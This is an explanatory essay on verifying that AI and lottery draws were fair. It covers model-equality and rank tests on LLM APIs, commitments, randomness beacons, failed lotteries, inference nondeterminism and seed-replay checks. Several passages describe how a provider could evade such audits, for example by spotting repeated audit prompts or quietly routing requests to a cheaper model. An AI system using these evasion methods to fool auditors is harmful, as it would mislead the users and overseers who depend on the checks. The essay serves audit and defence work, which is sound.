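*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether an API and a trusted copy of the model produce texts from the same distribution. The auditor collects texts from both, using the same prompts. The test counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token, and averages these counts over pairs of texts. If the distributions are the same, texts from different sources should match about as well as texts from the same source. A lower match between the sources is a sign that the API's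 distribution has changed.

With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as compression. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served models that differed from the versions Meta had published. One service's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Testing a service on a set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

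The test compares texts position by position, so it can miss differences in how words combine. Suppose one model answers two questions with "yes, no" half the time and "no, yes" the other half, while a second model answers "yes, yes" or "no, no" equally often. Both models answer "yes" to each question half the time, so the test can't distinguish them, although they never give the same pair of answers.

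A dishonest provider might also notice the same unusual prompts being repeated and use the proper model for those. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send each prompt only once and use ordinary requests from real conversations. For each prompt, they generate 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model, then rank the API's answer among them by how predictable its tokens are to that copy. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its answers land near one end too often, the models differ.

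This test was usually better than the earlier one at detecting heavy compression, but neither could reliably detect the lighter, 8-bit compression of two of the three models tested. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their test against a provider who knows exactly how it works. They also found that a detected difference can be trivial. The earlier test flagged one service with high confidence, largely because the service left out the space at the start of each answer.

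Honest providers also differ in more important ways, such as temperature or hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted both earlier tests to accept a range of these legitimate differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider who sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model. The company's own method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely under the advertised model. In 13 of 16 settings, it detected the same 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. In another setting, where the substitute was an older release of the same model running on the developer's own platform, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests.

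Passing such a test is therefore limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model. The test covers only the prompts the auditor tried. The rejected applicant could also learn that the company used the advertised model and still not know whether that model's odds were acceptable.

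### What the rates can't settle

The most serious objection to relying on rates is that one rigged decision barely affects them. If 10,000 people apply and each has a 40% chance of rejection, the company should expect about 4,000 rejections, and chance alone will commonly move the total by 50 or more. Someone who typed in B for one applicant would change the total by one at most.

An auditor can still detect repeated rigging if they know where to look. Suppose an applicant accuses a manager of rigging the results of five particular people, and all five were rejected. If each had a 40% chance of rejection, this would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. But the auditor must have a reason for choosing these five before seeing their results, because among thousands of applicants, anyone can find five rejected people with something in common. For a single suspicious case, comparing rates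 doesn't help, and Karvonen and colleagues' seed-based checks are a better fit.

Cryptography provides a deeper objection. Some watermarking schemes let a provider recognise its own model's text by replacing ordinary random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, calls a scheme undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell its output from the original model's, even if the algorithm can choose prompts based on earlier answers. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) uses a similar definition, which covers any number of responses an efficient tester could collect.

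The usual proof works by contradiction. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) compares a sampler that uses keyed numbers with one that uses truly random numbers. If an efficient test could distinguish their outputs, somebody could use it to distinguish the keyed numbers from random ones, and cryptographers assume this is impossible for a good generator. More runs wouldn't help the auditor, because the outputs would still look truly random after any feasible number of runs.

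Gao and colleagues' test could still detect a common kind of watermark that makes certain words more likely, because it changes the probabilities themselves. Keyed numbers aren't suspicious in themselves, since nearly all software uses pseudo-random numbers. If nobody uses the key to choose which inputs go into the system, applicants effectively face the stated odds. But someone with the key could work out the draws in advance and adjust an application to suit them, and the system would still pass every distribution audit. To rule this out, the company has to show that nobody could predict or choose the randomness for that application.

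A regulator wants to know whether a system treats groups differently. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Rates over many applications show this directly, but they are less useful to a rejected applicant, who wants to know about one decision and may not be reassured that the system treats people fairly on average.

But an auditor can also measure the rate for one application. If 980 of 1,000 runs on the applicant's file end in rejection, the draw made little difference, and the applicant would do better to challenge the company's criteria. If only 400 do, the applicant can show that the company's own system usually recommends an interview, which is a strong reason to ask for a second look even if the company did not rig the original draw.

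## Proving that a single draw was fair

An applicant who suspects that somebody rigged the draw needs evidence about that one draw. Publishing the company's software wouldn't be enough, as the computer scientist Joshua Kroll explains in a post for LSE, using the example of a computerised lottery. An expert could read the program and confirm that it picks winners at random, but couldn't confirm that it picked a particular winner. To check that, the expert would have to rerun the draw with the same random inputs, and these often come from things like the time of day, disk activity and mouse movements, which nobody can recreate later.

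A dishonest result is also hard to challenge if it could have come up honestly. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that the result is improper, because tails sometimes comes up. The applicant's rejection had a probability of 0.4, so it looks even less suspicious.

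### What to settle before the draw

A draw audit compares what happened with a rule, so the company has to settle the rule first. The rule consists of the options, which here are employees A, B and C, and their probabilities. A language model's probabilities depend on the model, its instructions, the application, settings such as the temperature, and the text written so far, so the company has to settle all of these too.

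It also has to fix how random numbers map to options. In the original run, A came first on the line from 0 to 1, followed by B and then C, and 0.72 landed on B. If the order had been B, C, A, then A would have covered everything above 0.4, and the same number would have led to an interview. Anyone who could choose the order after seeing the number could therefore change the applicant's outcome without changing the odds or the number.

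The last thing to settle is the source of the random number, which Kroll and colleagues want to be beyond the control of anyone with an interest in the result. The number must also be unpredictable, because an operator who knows it in advance can put a favourite in the winning position.

### Fixing a secret without revealing it

The company may have good reason to keep some of this private, since the model could be a trade secret and the applications contain personal details. It can still publish a commitment to them, which keeps the contents hidden and prevents anyone from changing them unnoticed.

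To commit to a secret, the company runs it through a cryptographic hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string, so the company can't swap the secret for another one later. The company also mixes in a long random number, which it reveals together with the secret. Without this number, an outsider could find a short secret by trying every possibility, which would take about a second for a number between one and a million.

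A commitment doesn't force anyone to reveal what they committed to. A company that dislikes the contents can claim to have lost the file, and outsiders will know that something is wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when one side destroys evidence.

### An airport search that travellers can check

Edward Felten, one of Kroll's co-authors, had earlier shown how to combine a commitment with public dice. In Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post that shares its title with the later article, an airport security agency wants to search 5% of travellers at random. Travellers shouldn't know in advance whether they will be searched, but should be able to check afterwards that nobody singled them out. The procedure has five steps:

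1. Before the checkpoint opens, the agency picks a secret number, R, and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Officials roll dice in public to produce a second number, Q.
3. The agency adds R and Q to get the key for the day.
4. When a traveller arrives, the agency puts the key and the traveller's name into a public formula, which gives "yes" for about 5% of names. Those travellers get searched.
5. At the end of the day, the agency reveals R. Travellers can check it against the commitment, add Q, and run the formula on their own names.

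Because the agency commits to R before the dice roll, it can't choose an R that cancels out the dice. R doesn't have to be random, since the dice prevent the agency from controlling the key, but it does have to be secret. Otherwise a smuggler could work out the key as soon as the dice landed and send somebody whose name gives "no". The formula prevents guards from deciding case by case, and the reveal lets any traveller show that an announced result was false. Guards can still break the rules on the day, because the procedure only detects cheating.

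The dice have to be able to produce many different numbers. With a single die, only six keys would be possible for any given R, and the agency could search for an R that selects a particular traveller under all six. The chance that a random R does this is 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million, and a computer could try that many in minutes.

Felten's readers also noticed that a smuggler could send an accomplice through under a common name and, if the guards didn't search the accomplice, follow under the same name, carrying a weapon. Felten agreed that the "name" had to be unique and outside the traveller's control, and suggested always searching anyone who came through twice in a day. Another option was to add the time of arrival to the formula, but a reader pointed out that the agency could probably change the result by delaying someone a few seconds.

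Other readers thought it would be simpler for travellers to roll a die at the checkpoint. Felten accepted that this would work here, but wanted a method that also covered more complicated decisions. A companion post by Princeton CITP gives the example of an agency with a secret list of people it always searches. The agency can commit to the list each morning. With further cryptography, a traveller can then confirm that a search followed the rules without learning whether the list or the dice caused it.

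### Drawing again in secret

A draw can pass all these checks even if the operator made several and discarded the rest. If each seed has a 40% chance of producing a rejection, a hiring manager who privately tries seeds until one rejects the applicant has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding within five tries, and an auditor sees only the run the manager kept.

Rarer outcomes just take longer to get. Kroll and colleagues note that a machine with numbered balls produces only a few results per hour, while a computer can try thousands or millions in minutes.

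Committing to the seed doesn't help if the manager tries seeds first and commits to the one that worked. Committing before the application arrives is better, but the manager can still add spaces to the application until the model rejects it. If the seed produces a list of numbers and each application gets the next one, the manager could instead reorder the applications.

To block these tricks, the company should tie each random number to a fixed application number and commit to the whole file. It should then add a random number that nobody knew when it made the commitment. Kroll and colleagues suggest that applicants could supply one on the application form. The company can't steer the result because it fixed its own number first, and applicants can't because they don't know the company's number.

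The company could still run the whole procedure five times and show the applicant only one of the runs. Preventing that requires an outside record of how many draws took place.

### A draft lottery with badly mixed capsules

Real lotteries have failed in different ways, and the audit that exposed one failure would have missed another. On December 1, 1969, US officials drew 366 capsules from a glass bowl on live television. Each contained a birthday, and young men would be called up during the Vietnam War in the order their birthdays were drawn. The military later called men born on the first 195 dates drawn, according to LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*.

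*Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) describes how two officials had mixed the capsules. They put the January capsules into a box, added February's, pushed the two groups together with a piece of cardboard, and repeated this with each later month, so January's capsules were mixed 11 times and December's only once. One of the officials shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs. Shortly before the draw, somebody poured the capsules into the bowl, and nobody stirred them. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

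In a fair draw, the average draft number for each month should be near 183.5. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) lists the averages that Fienberg reported. They were above 183.5 for each of the first six months and below it for each of the last six, ranging from 225.8 for March to 121.5 for December. There are 924 ways to choose which six months come out high, and only two of them put all six in the same half of the year. That proportion, one in 462, is close to the odds of one in 500 that The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported two weeks after the draw.

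The correlation between birthday and draft number uses all 366 dates and gives much stronger evidence. It was −0.226, according to the University of Notre Dame. Fewer than one fair draw in 50,000 would produce a correlation that far from zero.

This was in effect a distribution audit. Although the lottery took place only once, it contained 366 draws, enough to show a pattern. An auditor who checked only the televised draw would have found nothing wrong, because the officials drew the capsules openly and recorded them correctly. Someone who watched the mixing could have raised the alarm beforehand, and the 1940 draft lottery had been a warning. Fienberg writes that officials in 1940 poured in 9,000 numbered capsules in lots of about 100, and that no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws.

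The statistician John Tukey led a group that worked out how to repair the lottery. "Randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result," Tukey wrote in a draft statement that Johnson and colleagues quote. How a result looks doesn't show whether the draw was fair, so people have to know how the process works. Tukey suggested, for instance, testing the stirring with black and white capsules.

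Tukey also recommended using more than one source of randomness. If two people each toss a coin and the result depends on whether the coins match, the odds are even as long as one coin is fair, even if the other has two heads. Felten's dice protect travellers for the same reason. The draft officials adopted a version of this idea. One random process matched birthdays with arbitrary numbers, and a second matched those numbers with places in the draft. Statisticians prepared 50 random orderings for the new procedure, according to *Randomization and the Draft Lottery*.

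### A visa lottery that didn't randomize

The US diversity visa lottery is for people from countries that have sent few immigrants to the United States. For the lottery it ran in 2011, the State Department received nearly 15 million petitions over 30 days and had to select 100,000 of them at random. The D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012) recounts that 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days, and that people complained about this pattern soon after the department posted the results.

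The department was using a new program that, in the court's words, "didn't randomize". It took petitions in the order in which the database had stored them, which favored earlier petitions. The 2% of winners with later petitions got in only because the database had put those petitions into gaps on its hard drives. About 22,000 winners had already seen the results when the department cancelled them and held a new lottery. The court upheld that decision.

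The State Department OIG's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that the new computer program had replaced a commercial one that had worked for years. The contractor had tested only whether each region's limit and the total number of winners were correct.

Here too, people spotted the fault in the distribution of the results. The department could have found it earlier by running the program twice on the same invented petitions and seeing that the same ones won both times. Replaying the real lottery from a recorded seed would not have revealed the fault, because a program that ignores its seed gives the same result every time and so passes the check.

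Kroll and colleagues use this lottery to show how a better design would work. The department would publish a commitment to its program long before the draw, and another to the petitions. It would build the seed from a number it had already committed to and a random number from a public ceremony or outside organisations. After the draw, it would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed petitions, gives the announced winners. Such a proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so even outsiders could check the result while applicants' names stayed private. Privacy matters here because some people suspect winners of having secretly helped the US government, and winners may face reprisals.

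By itself, the new design would not have caught the 2011 error, because the proof would only have confirmed that the department used its faulty program. Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body to check that the program does what the law requires. They admit that it is hard to prove that the department added no fake petitions. If a fake petition won, the department could later give its place to anyone it liked.

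### A lottery machine with three special days

Eddie Tipton was the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built random-number machines for several US states, and he wrote software for the machines. Investigators became suspicious of a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot from December 2010. Iowa's Supreme Court later overturned Tipton's conviction over that jackpot because the investigation had taken too long, according to the Associated Press's *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017). By then, Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to a charge that covered the rigging of other jackpots.

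*State of Wisconsin v. Tipton* (2016), a criminal complaint from the Wisconsin Department of Justice, explains how the scheme worked on that state's machines. They drew numbers normally on most days, but one file contained an exception for three dates each year, which applied if the date fell on a Wednesday or Saturday and the draw took place after 8 p.m. For those draws, the machine calculated its seeds from known facts, such as its own name and the range of numbers in the game, so anyone who knew the formula could work out the winning numbers in advance. A friend of Tipton's told investigators about receiving index cards with numbers to play on December 29, 2007. One set won a $2 million jackpot.

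A distribution audit would almost certainly have missed this. Wisconsin's game had two draws a week, and only four of the roughly 300 draws between December 2007 and December 2010 met all the conditions. Testers could have run the machine a million times on a Tuesday without noticing anything. The numbers in the four draws that did meet the conditions looked as random as any others.

Investigators found the evidence by examining the machines and individual draws. A consultant discovered that the file differed from the one the association had submitted for outside checking, then recreated the conditions of the four draws on the original machines and got the same numbers. ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging* reports that, according to an investigator's affidavit, the code was installed after a security firm had audited the machine.

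The friend also said that Tipton had made the altered file match the legitimate one in size and checksum, a short number used to detect accidental errors. Forging a match is often easy for a simple checksum but infeasible for a good cryptographic hash, so a published commitment to the approved program would have exposed the change if someone had compared it with the program on the machine. A public dice roll after ticket sales closed would have been safer still. If the winning numbers had depended on the roll, Tipton couldn't have known which numbers to buy. If the machine had ignored the roll, anyone could have found the mismatch by recalculating the draw.

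### Random numbers that everyone can see

A public ceremony is practical for an annual lottery, but a company with 50,000 applications needs a faster method, such as a randomness beacon. This service publishes a new random number on a fixed schedule. Nobody should be able to predict the number beforehand, and anyone should be able to confirm afterwards which number was published and when.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a beacon based on quantum measurements. Users have to trust the institute. Kroll and colleagues explain that some don't because it previously approved a random number generator that could contain a secret weakness, and the National Security Agency very likely made use of this.

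Another beacon, drand, divides trust among many organisations. Each holds part of a secret key, and when enough of them cooperate, they produce a digital signature for the current round. A hash of the signature becomes the random number. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the organisations can't try several and pick the one they like. One drand network publishes a number every three seconds, and nobody can predict it unless enough of the organisations conspire.

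A beacon doesn't stop anyone from drawing repeatedly, but a scheme from November 2026 also deals with that problem. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) consider the owner of a private set of test questions for AI models. Publishing the questions would let developers train on them, so the owner shows auditors only a sample. The auditors need to know that the owner didn't pick the best questions.

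In this scheme, the owner commits to every question and registers the full list with several independent servers. The sample depends on a drand number that comes out a few seconds later. Each server signs a receipt with the time of registration and rejects any list that arrives too late. Anyone can use the receipts to work out which questions the owner has to reveal.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are faulty and the auditors see 100. A single honest sample has a 0.35 probability of missing all 10. If the owner secretly draws five samples and shows the most favorable one, the probability rises to 0.88. To prevent this, the auditors and the owner agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. This works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

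The owner could still see an unfavourable sample, blame a broken server, and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditors ask the servers directly what the owner registered, and they count an unfinished audit as a failed one. An honest owner can therefore fail because of a genuine fault. In the researchers' tests, the servers that accepted a list always agreed on which drand number to use, but these tests ran on local machines, and nobody has yet used the scheme in a real audit. The scheme also covers only the questions on the list, so the audit cannot detect faulty questions that the owner leaves off.

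The screening company could use much the same method. It would use the applicant's number to register commitments to the application, the model, the instructions, the settings and the order of the options, and then wait a few seconds for the beacon. Unlike the airport, it wouldn't need a secret number, because nobody can take advantage of the beacon once everything else is fixed. The servers would reject a second attempt under the same number. Applicants should get their numbers when they apply; otherwise a manager could enter the same person five times under five numbers.

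An auditor would still have to confirm that the registered model gives A, B and C those probabilities and that the beacon's number selects B. This requires either rerunning the model with a known seed, which is harder than it sounds, or asking for a zero-knowledge proof. Karamuk and colleagues say such a proof takes far more computation than their own scheme.

### A fair draw from bad odds

If the company did all this, the applicant could be confident that nobody had chosen B on purpose. But the proof would be equally convincing if the draw had landed on C and the model had considered C only because of the applicant's birthplace. As Kroll and colleagues point out, showing that an organisation followed its announced rule doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

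How much it matters to prove a draw was fair depends on where the odds came from. In the visa lottery, the law requires a random order, and the State Department had promised everyone in a region an equal chance. A losing applicant who can verify the draw has little left to object to, except perhaps the law. No law or promise supports the screening company's odds. If comparison with B was a bad way to judge the applicant, the rejection is still a bad decision after the company proves that it drew B by chance.

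## Replaying a draw: seeds, reproducibility and what-if questions

An auditor who has the company's model, its settings and a random number from the beacon still has to rerun the model to see whether it picks B. A language model often produces different text when it runs twice on the same input, even with random draws switched off. The auditor therefore has to decide how close a match to demand and what a match would prove.

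### Four kinds of sameness

People use "reproducible" for at least four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

| Property | Input | Random numbers | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | same | same | every token |
| Approximate replay | same | same | everything except small differences that rounding can explain |
| Pseudo-determinism | same | fresh | the answer, on almost every run |
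| Replicability | fresh data from the same source | same | the answer, on most pairs of runs |

A draw audit needs exact or approximate replay, because it asks about a run that has already happened.

Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser introduced pseudo-deterministic algorithms for problems with several correct answers. For example, if only remainders after division by 7 count, both 3 and 4 are square roots of 2, because 9 and 16 each leave a remainder of 2. When a very large prime replaces 7, fast methods for finding such roots make random draws and may return either one. A program that always reports the smaller root gives the same answer every time, even though it still draws at random. Two runs of the screening system on the applicant's file disagree 48% of the time, so the system is far from pseudo-deterministic.

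A weaker version lets the program keep some of its random numbers. *Reproducibility and Pseudo-Determinism in Log-Space* (2018) describes programs with very little memory whose output depends on only a few of the random bits they draw. A program can store those few bits and, with high probability, give the same output again even if all its other bits are new. In the screening case, the company would store the choice of employee. It could reproduce the rejection from the letter B alone, but it couldn't tell from the letter how B was chosen.

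Replicability is about data. Impagliazzo and colleagues defined it in *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022), where they called it reproducibility. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every source of data,

Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

Here S and S′ are two independent samples from the source, and r is the string of random numbers that both runs share.

Suppose two auditors each study 10,000 applications from the same pool and estimate interview rates of 60.7% and 61.3%. They could both publish 60% by rounding to the nearest 10 points, but if the true rate were 65%, one might easily round up and the other down. They can make this unlikely by using the same cut-offs, spaced 10 points apart, with the position of the first chosen at random. Two estimates 0.6 points apart then fall on opposite sides of a cut-off only 6% of the time, whatever the true rate is. The published figure is less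 precise, however, and may be off by about five points.

The auditors have to use the same random cut-offs, or they will round to different figures. In practice, the two runs can share a seed. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) calls shared randomness crucial and notes that some learning tasks have no replicable algorithm without it. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) still uses the definition of replicability based on shared randomness.

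*Reproducibility in Learning* also says that a program that takes no data samples always gives the same results when rerun with the same random numbers. This is obviously true in theory, but it is often false on the servers that run language models.

### Why the same input can give different text

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different totals over 10,000 random orderings.

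When a language model computes its scores, the software normally fixes the order of the additions in advance. A common theory is that the order varies because a graphics processor has many cores that work in parallel and may finish in any order, but when Thinking Machines Lab tested this by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one processor, it got exactly the same result each time.

But the order it fixes depends on how many requests the server is processing together in a batch. With a large batch, each core can add up all the terms of a sum by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the subtotals. The two methods round at different points. Given the same batch, the server would do exactly the same thing, but a user can't see or control which other requests are in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues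 add that, in models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, those other requests can also affect which subnetworks a token goes to.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, which produced 80 different outputs. The lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. The most common answer came up only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

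The lab solves this by adding the terms in the same order whatever the batch size. In the model's attention step, which combines information from earlier tokens, this means splitting the text into parts of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of parts. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

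It also made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new software, about 60% longer, though the lab had not tried hard to speed it up. Some developers may accept the delay because they train a model on its own output, and small differences between the program that generates the text and the program that trains the model on it can ruin the training. In one of the lab's experiments, performance collapsed partway through unless the developers corrected for these differences or removed them.

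Within weeks, SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, offered deterministic output based on the lab's work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). A company that runs its own model can therefore get exact replay if it keeps the same hardware and software and accepts slower answers. People who audit outside providers still don't count on exact replay. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), Guo, Qu and colleagues call it infeasible because they consider numerical differences unavoidable. That is too strong for a company that controls its own servers, but reasonable for a provider that uses several kinds of processor and doesn't want to slow them all down.

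Small differences matter because they add up over a long text. Suppose a replay picks the same token as the original 99% of the time when the preceding text is the same. The chance of reproducing all 500 tokens of a decision is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, so an auditor who required an exact match would wrongly accuse nearly every honest company. After the first mismatch, the model is continuing a different text, and the rest may have little in common with the original.

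### Drawing by adding noise

Approximate replay is easier to understand with the sampling method that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and most similar programs use. Instead of generating one number and looking it up on a line from 0 to 1, the program generates a separate number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It converts each into Gumbel noise, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, with the formula

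g = −ln(−ln u)

It then multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total.

In the screening case, with a temperature of 1, the numbers might be 0.30 for employee A, 0.90 for B and 0.50 for C.

| Employee | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | −0.19 | 1.60 |
| B | 1.10 | 2.25 | 3.35 |
| C | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

B wins this draw because it got a lot of noise. Over many draws, A would still win 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

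To see why, we can treat the draw as a race. The option with the highest total is also the one with the shortest finishing time, where the time is −ln u divided by the option's probability. A larger probability gives a shorter time for the same u, and it can be shown that each option finishes first with exactly its assigned probability. Here the times are about 2.0 for A, 0.35 for B and 6.9 for C.

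The numbers u come from the seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can recreate the noise for every token. Any remaining disagreement must come from the scores.

### Checking a draw without an exact match

Karvonen and colleagues built a test on this, called Token-DiFR. The checker doesn't ask a trusted copy of the model to write the text again. It gives the copy the whole finished text and gets the scores at every position at once, which is typically three to five times faster than writing. At each position, it adds the recreated noise to the scores and finds the token that should have won. It then calculates

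gap = highest total − total of the token in the text

The gap is zero if the right token won. If rounding changed the winner, the gap is usually small, because rounding can only do this when two totals are nearly equal. The checker always continues from the recorded text, so a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the check at the next.

Suppose the model drew B, but an employee changed the record to A to get a friend an interview. The checker would find a gap of 3.35 − 1.60 = 1.75 at that token.

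Karvonen and colleagues' exact-match rate of more than 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because most tokens in a text are nearly certain and would be chosen with almost any noise. Their detailed results give the token match rates for an honest provider and for one that used the wrong seed.

| Model | Honest provider | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% |
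| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95% to nearly 100%, depending on hardware and software | 85% |

Even when a provider uses different random numbers throughout, 85% of tokens can match, and a checker might think the replay had nearly worked. The gaps are a better guide. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was about 0.5 with the wrong seed and almost zero for an honest provider.

The test was good at detecting large deviations. With batches of 100 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a batch with the wrong seed looked more suspicious than one with the right seed 99.99% of the time. Batches of 300 tokens gave a similar result for a heavily compressed version of the model. Milder compression of part of the model's working memory usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

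The checker could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0 when the honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B came from different processors and set-ups. Even with 10,000 tokens, the altered batch looked more suspicious only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When provider and checker used the same type of processor and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to tell the two temperatures apart. So a company that wants its draws to be checkable should record its hardware and software along with the seed.

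Hardware matters even more for a single suspicious token. With Llama 3.1 8B, only about one honest token in 10,000 had a gap above 1.9, not counting tokens that the checker's top-k or top-p settings had ruled out. A gap of 1.75 at the employee's name would be strong evidence that someone had changed it. But when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on one type of processor and the checker used another, one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 4. An honest text of 500 tokens would then have a roughly 40% chance of containing at least one gap that large, so a gap of 1.75 would be very weak evidence of a change.

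### Compared with checking the odds

Token-DiFR needs one pass through each text, whereas the rank-based test of a provider's distribution needs 100 trusted answers for every prompt. Token-DiFR is also harder to fool. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that used a compressed model and lowered the temperature until its text was, on average, as predictable as the real model's. A checker who looked only at predictability did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression. A known seed leaves only two or three plausible tokens even at the positions where provider and checker disagree.

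The checker needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact sampling method. Customers of a company that keeps its models secret therefore can't run the test, but the company could run it on its own servers. That might be worth doing, since Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and went unnoticed for weeks.

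Some checks use the model's internal calculations instead of the draw. In one version, the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of these calculations with each text, and the checker compares it with the fingerprint from a trusted copy. This can reveal heavy compression of the model within two tokens and doesn't require a seed. But the fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it drew the words. An employee could type in B, or any other text, then run the correct model over it and send a perfect fingerprint.

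A zero-knowledge proof would avoid having to share the model, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters, so a decision of 500 tokens would take about 15 days. Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by having the provider prove only how far its scores were from those of an ideal, unrounded version of the model, and only for a small random selection of requests. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of the cheating, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of exposing it. They designed this for providers who cheat on a large scale to save money, and it would almost certainly miss a manager who rigs one rejection.

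Greedy decoding involves no random noise, so anyone with a copy of the model can check a provider without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues did this for five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. One was close to the full-precision model, and another matched the compression it advertised. The other three differed more, but at least two of them used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by using the proper model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

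### What a successful replay proves

If the replay works, the auditor knows that the registered model, given that application, those settings and that seed, produces the comparison with B. The auditor also knows that nobody typed B in afterwards and that the company didn't use another model.

Replaying a draw doesn't show that the company chose the seed fairly. If a manager discards four runs and keeps another, the one they keep will still replay correctly, which is why the commitments and the beacon have to come before the run. If a company used the seed 42 for every applicant, every decision would replay perfectly, but applicants with the same odds and the same preceding text would get the same number, and anyone who had seen one run could predict the next.

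A replay also doesn't show that the decision was good. If a calculator has a faulty multiplication key, pressing the same keys again gives the same wrong answer. Replay can help somebody find a fault in the system, because they can stop the run at any step and look at the scores. But they still need a separate argument about what a good decision would have been.

A company that sets the temperature to zero to avoid complaints about unlucky draws would still have to justify the screening model's choice. The model would always choose A because A had the highest score, which explains the choice but doesn't justify it. To justify it, the company would have to show that the highest score identifies the best comparison. If it had kept the draw, it would have had to show something similar about the odds.

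Removing the draw can also hide how doubtful a decision was. Suppose another applicant's probabilities are 0.35 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.32 for C. Greedy decoding always gives this applicant an interview because A leads by two percentage points, even though the other two comparisons, with 65% of the probability, result in rejection. If A's lead were much smaller, rounding could decide the outcome, which might then depend on how busy the server was.

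### What would have happened otherwise

A rejected applicant may have a different use for the seed. Suppose the applicant's two-year employment gap raised B's probability, and without it the probabilities would have been 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.1 for C. The chance of rejection would have been 0.2 instead of 0.4. But the applicant may want to know whether the company would have offered an interview with the same seed.

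The answer depends on how the program draws. One program looks up a single number on a line, which in this case was 0.72. Without the gap, A would have covered everything up to 0.8, so the model would have picked A and recommended an interview. The other program uses Gumbel noise. With the same numbers as before (0.30, 0.90 and 0.50), the finishing times without the gap would be about 1.5 for A, 1.05 for B and 6.9 for C. B still finishes first, so the applicant is still rejected. The two programs give different answers even though both originally drew B and their odds match each other before and after the change.

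This can happen whenever there are at least three options. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the second is drawn. Which option would have been drawn if the probabilities had been 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1?

With Gumbel noise, the second option always wins again. Its probability doubles, so its finishing time halves, while the first option's time falls by only a fifth and the third's quadruples. The second option was already ahead, so neither can overtake it.

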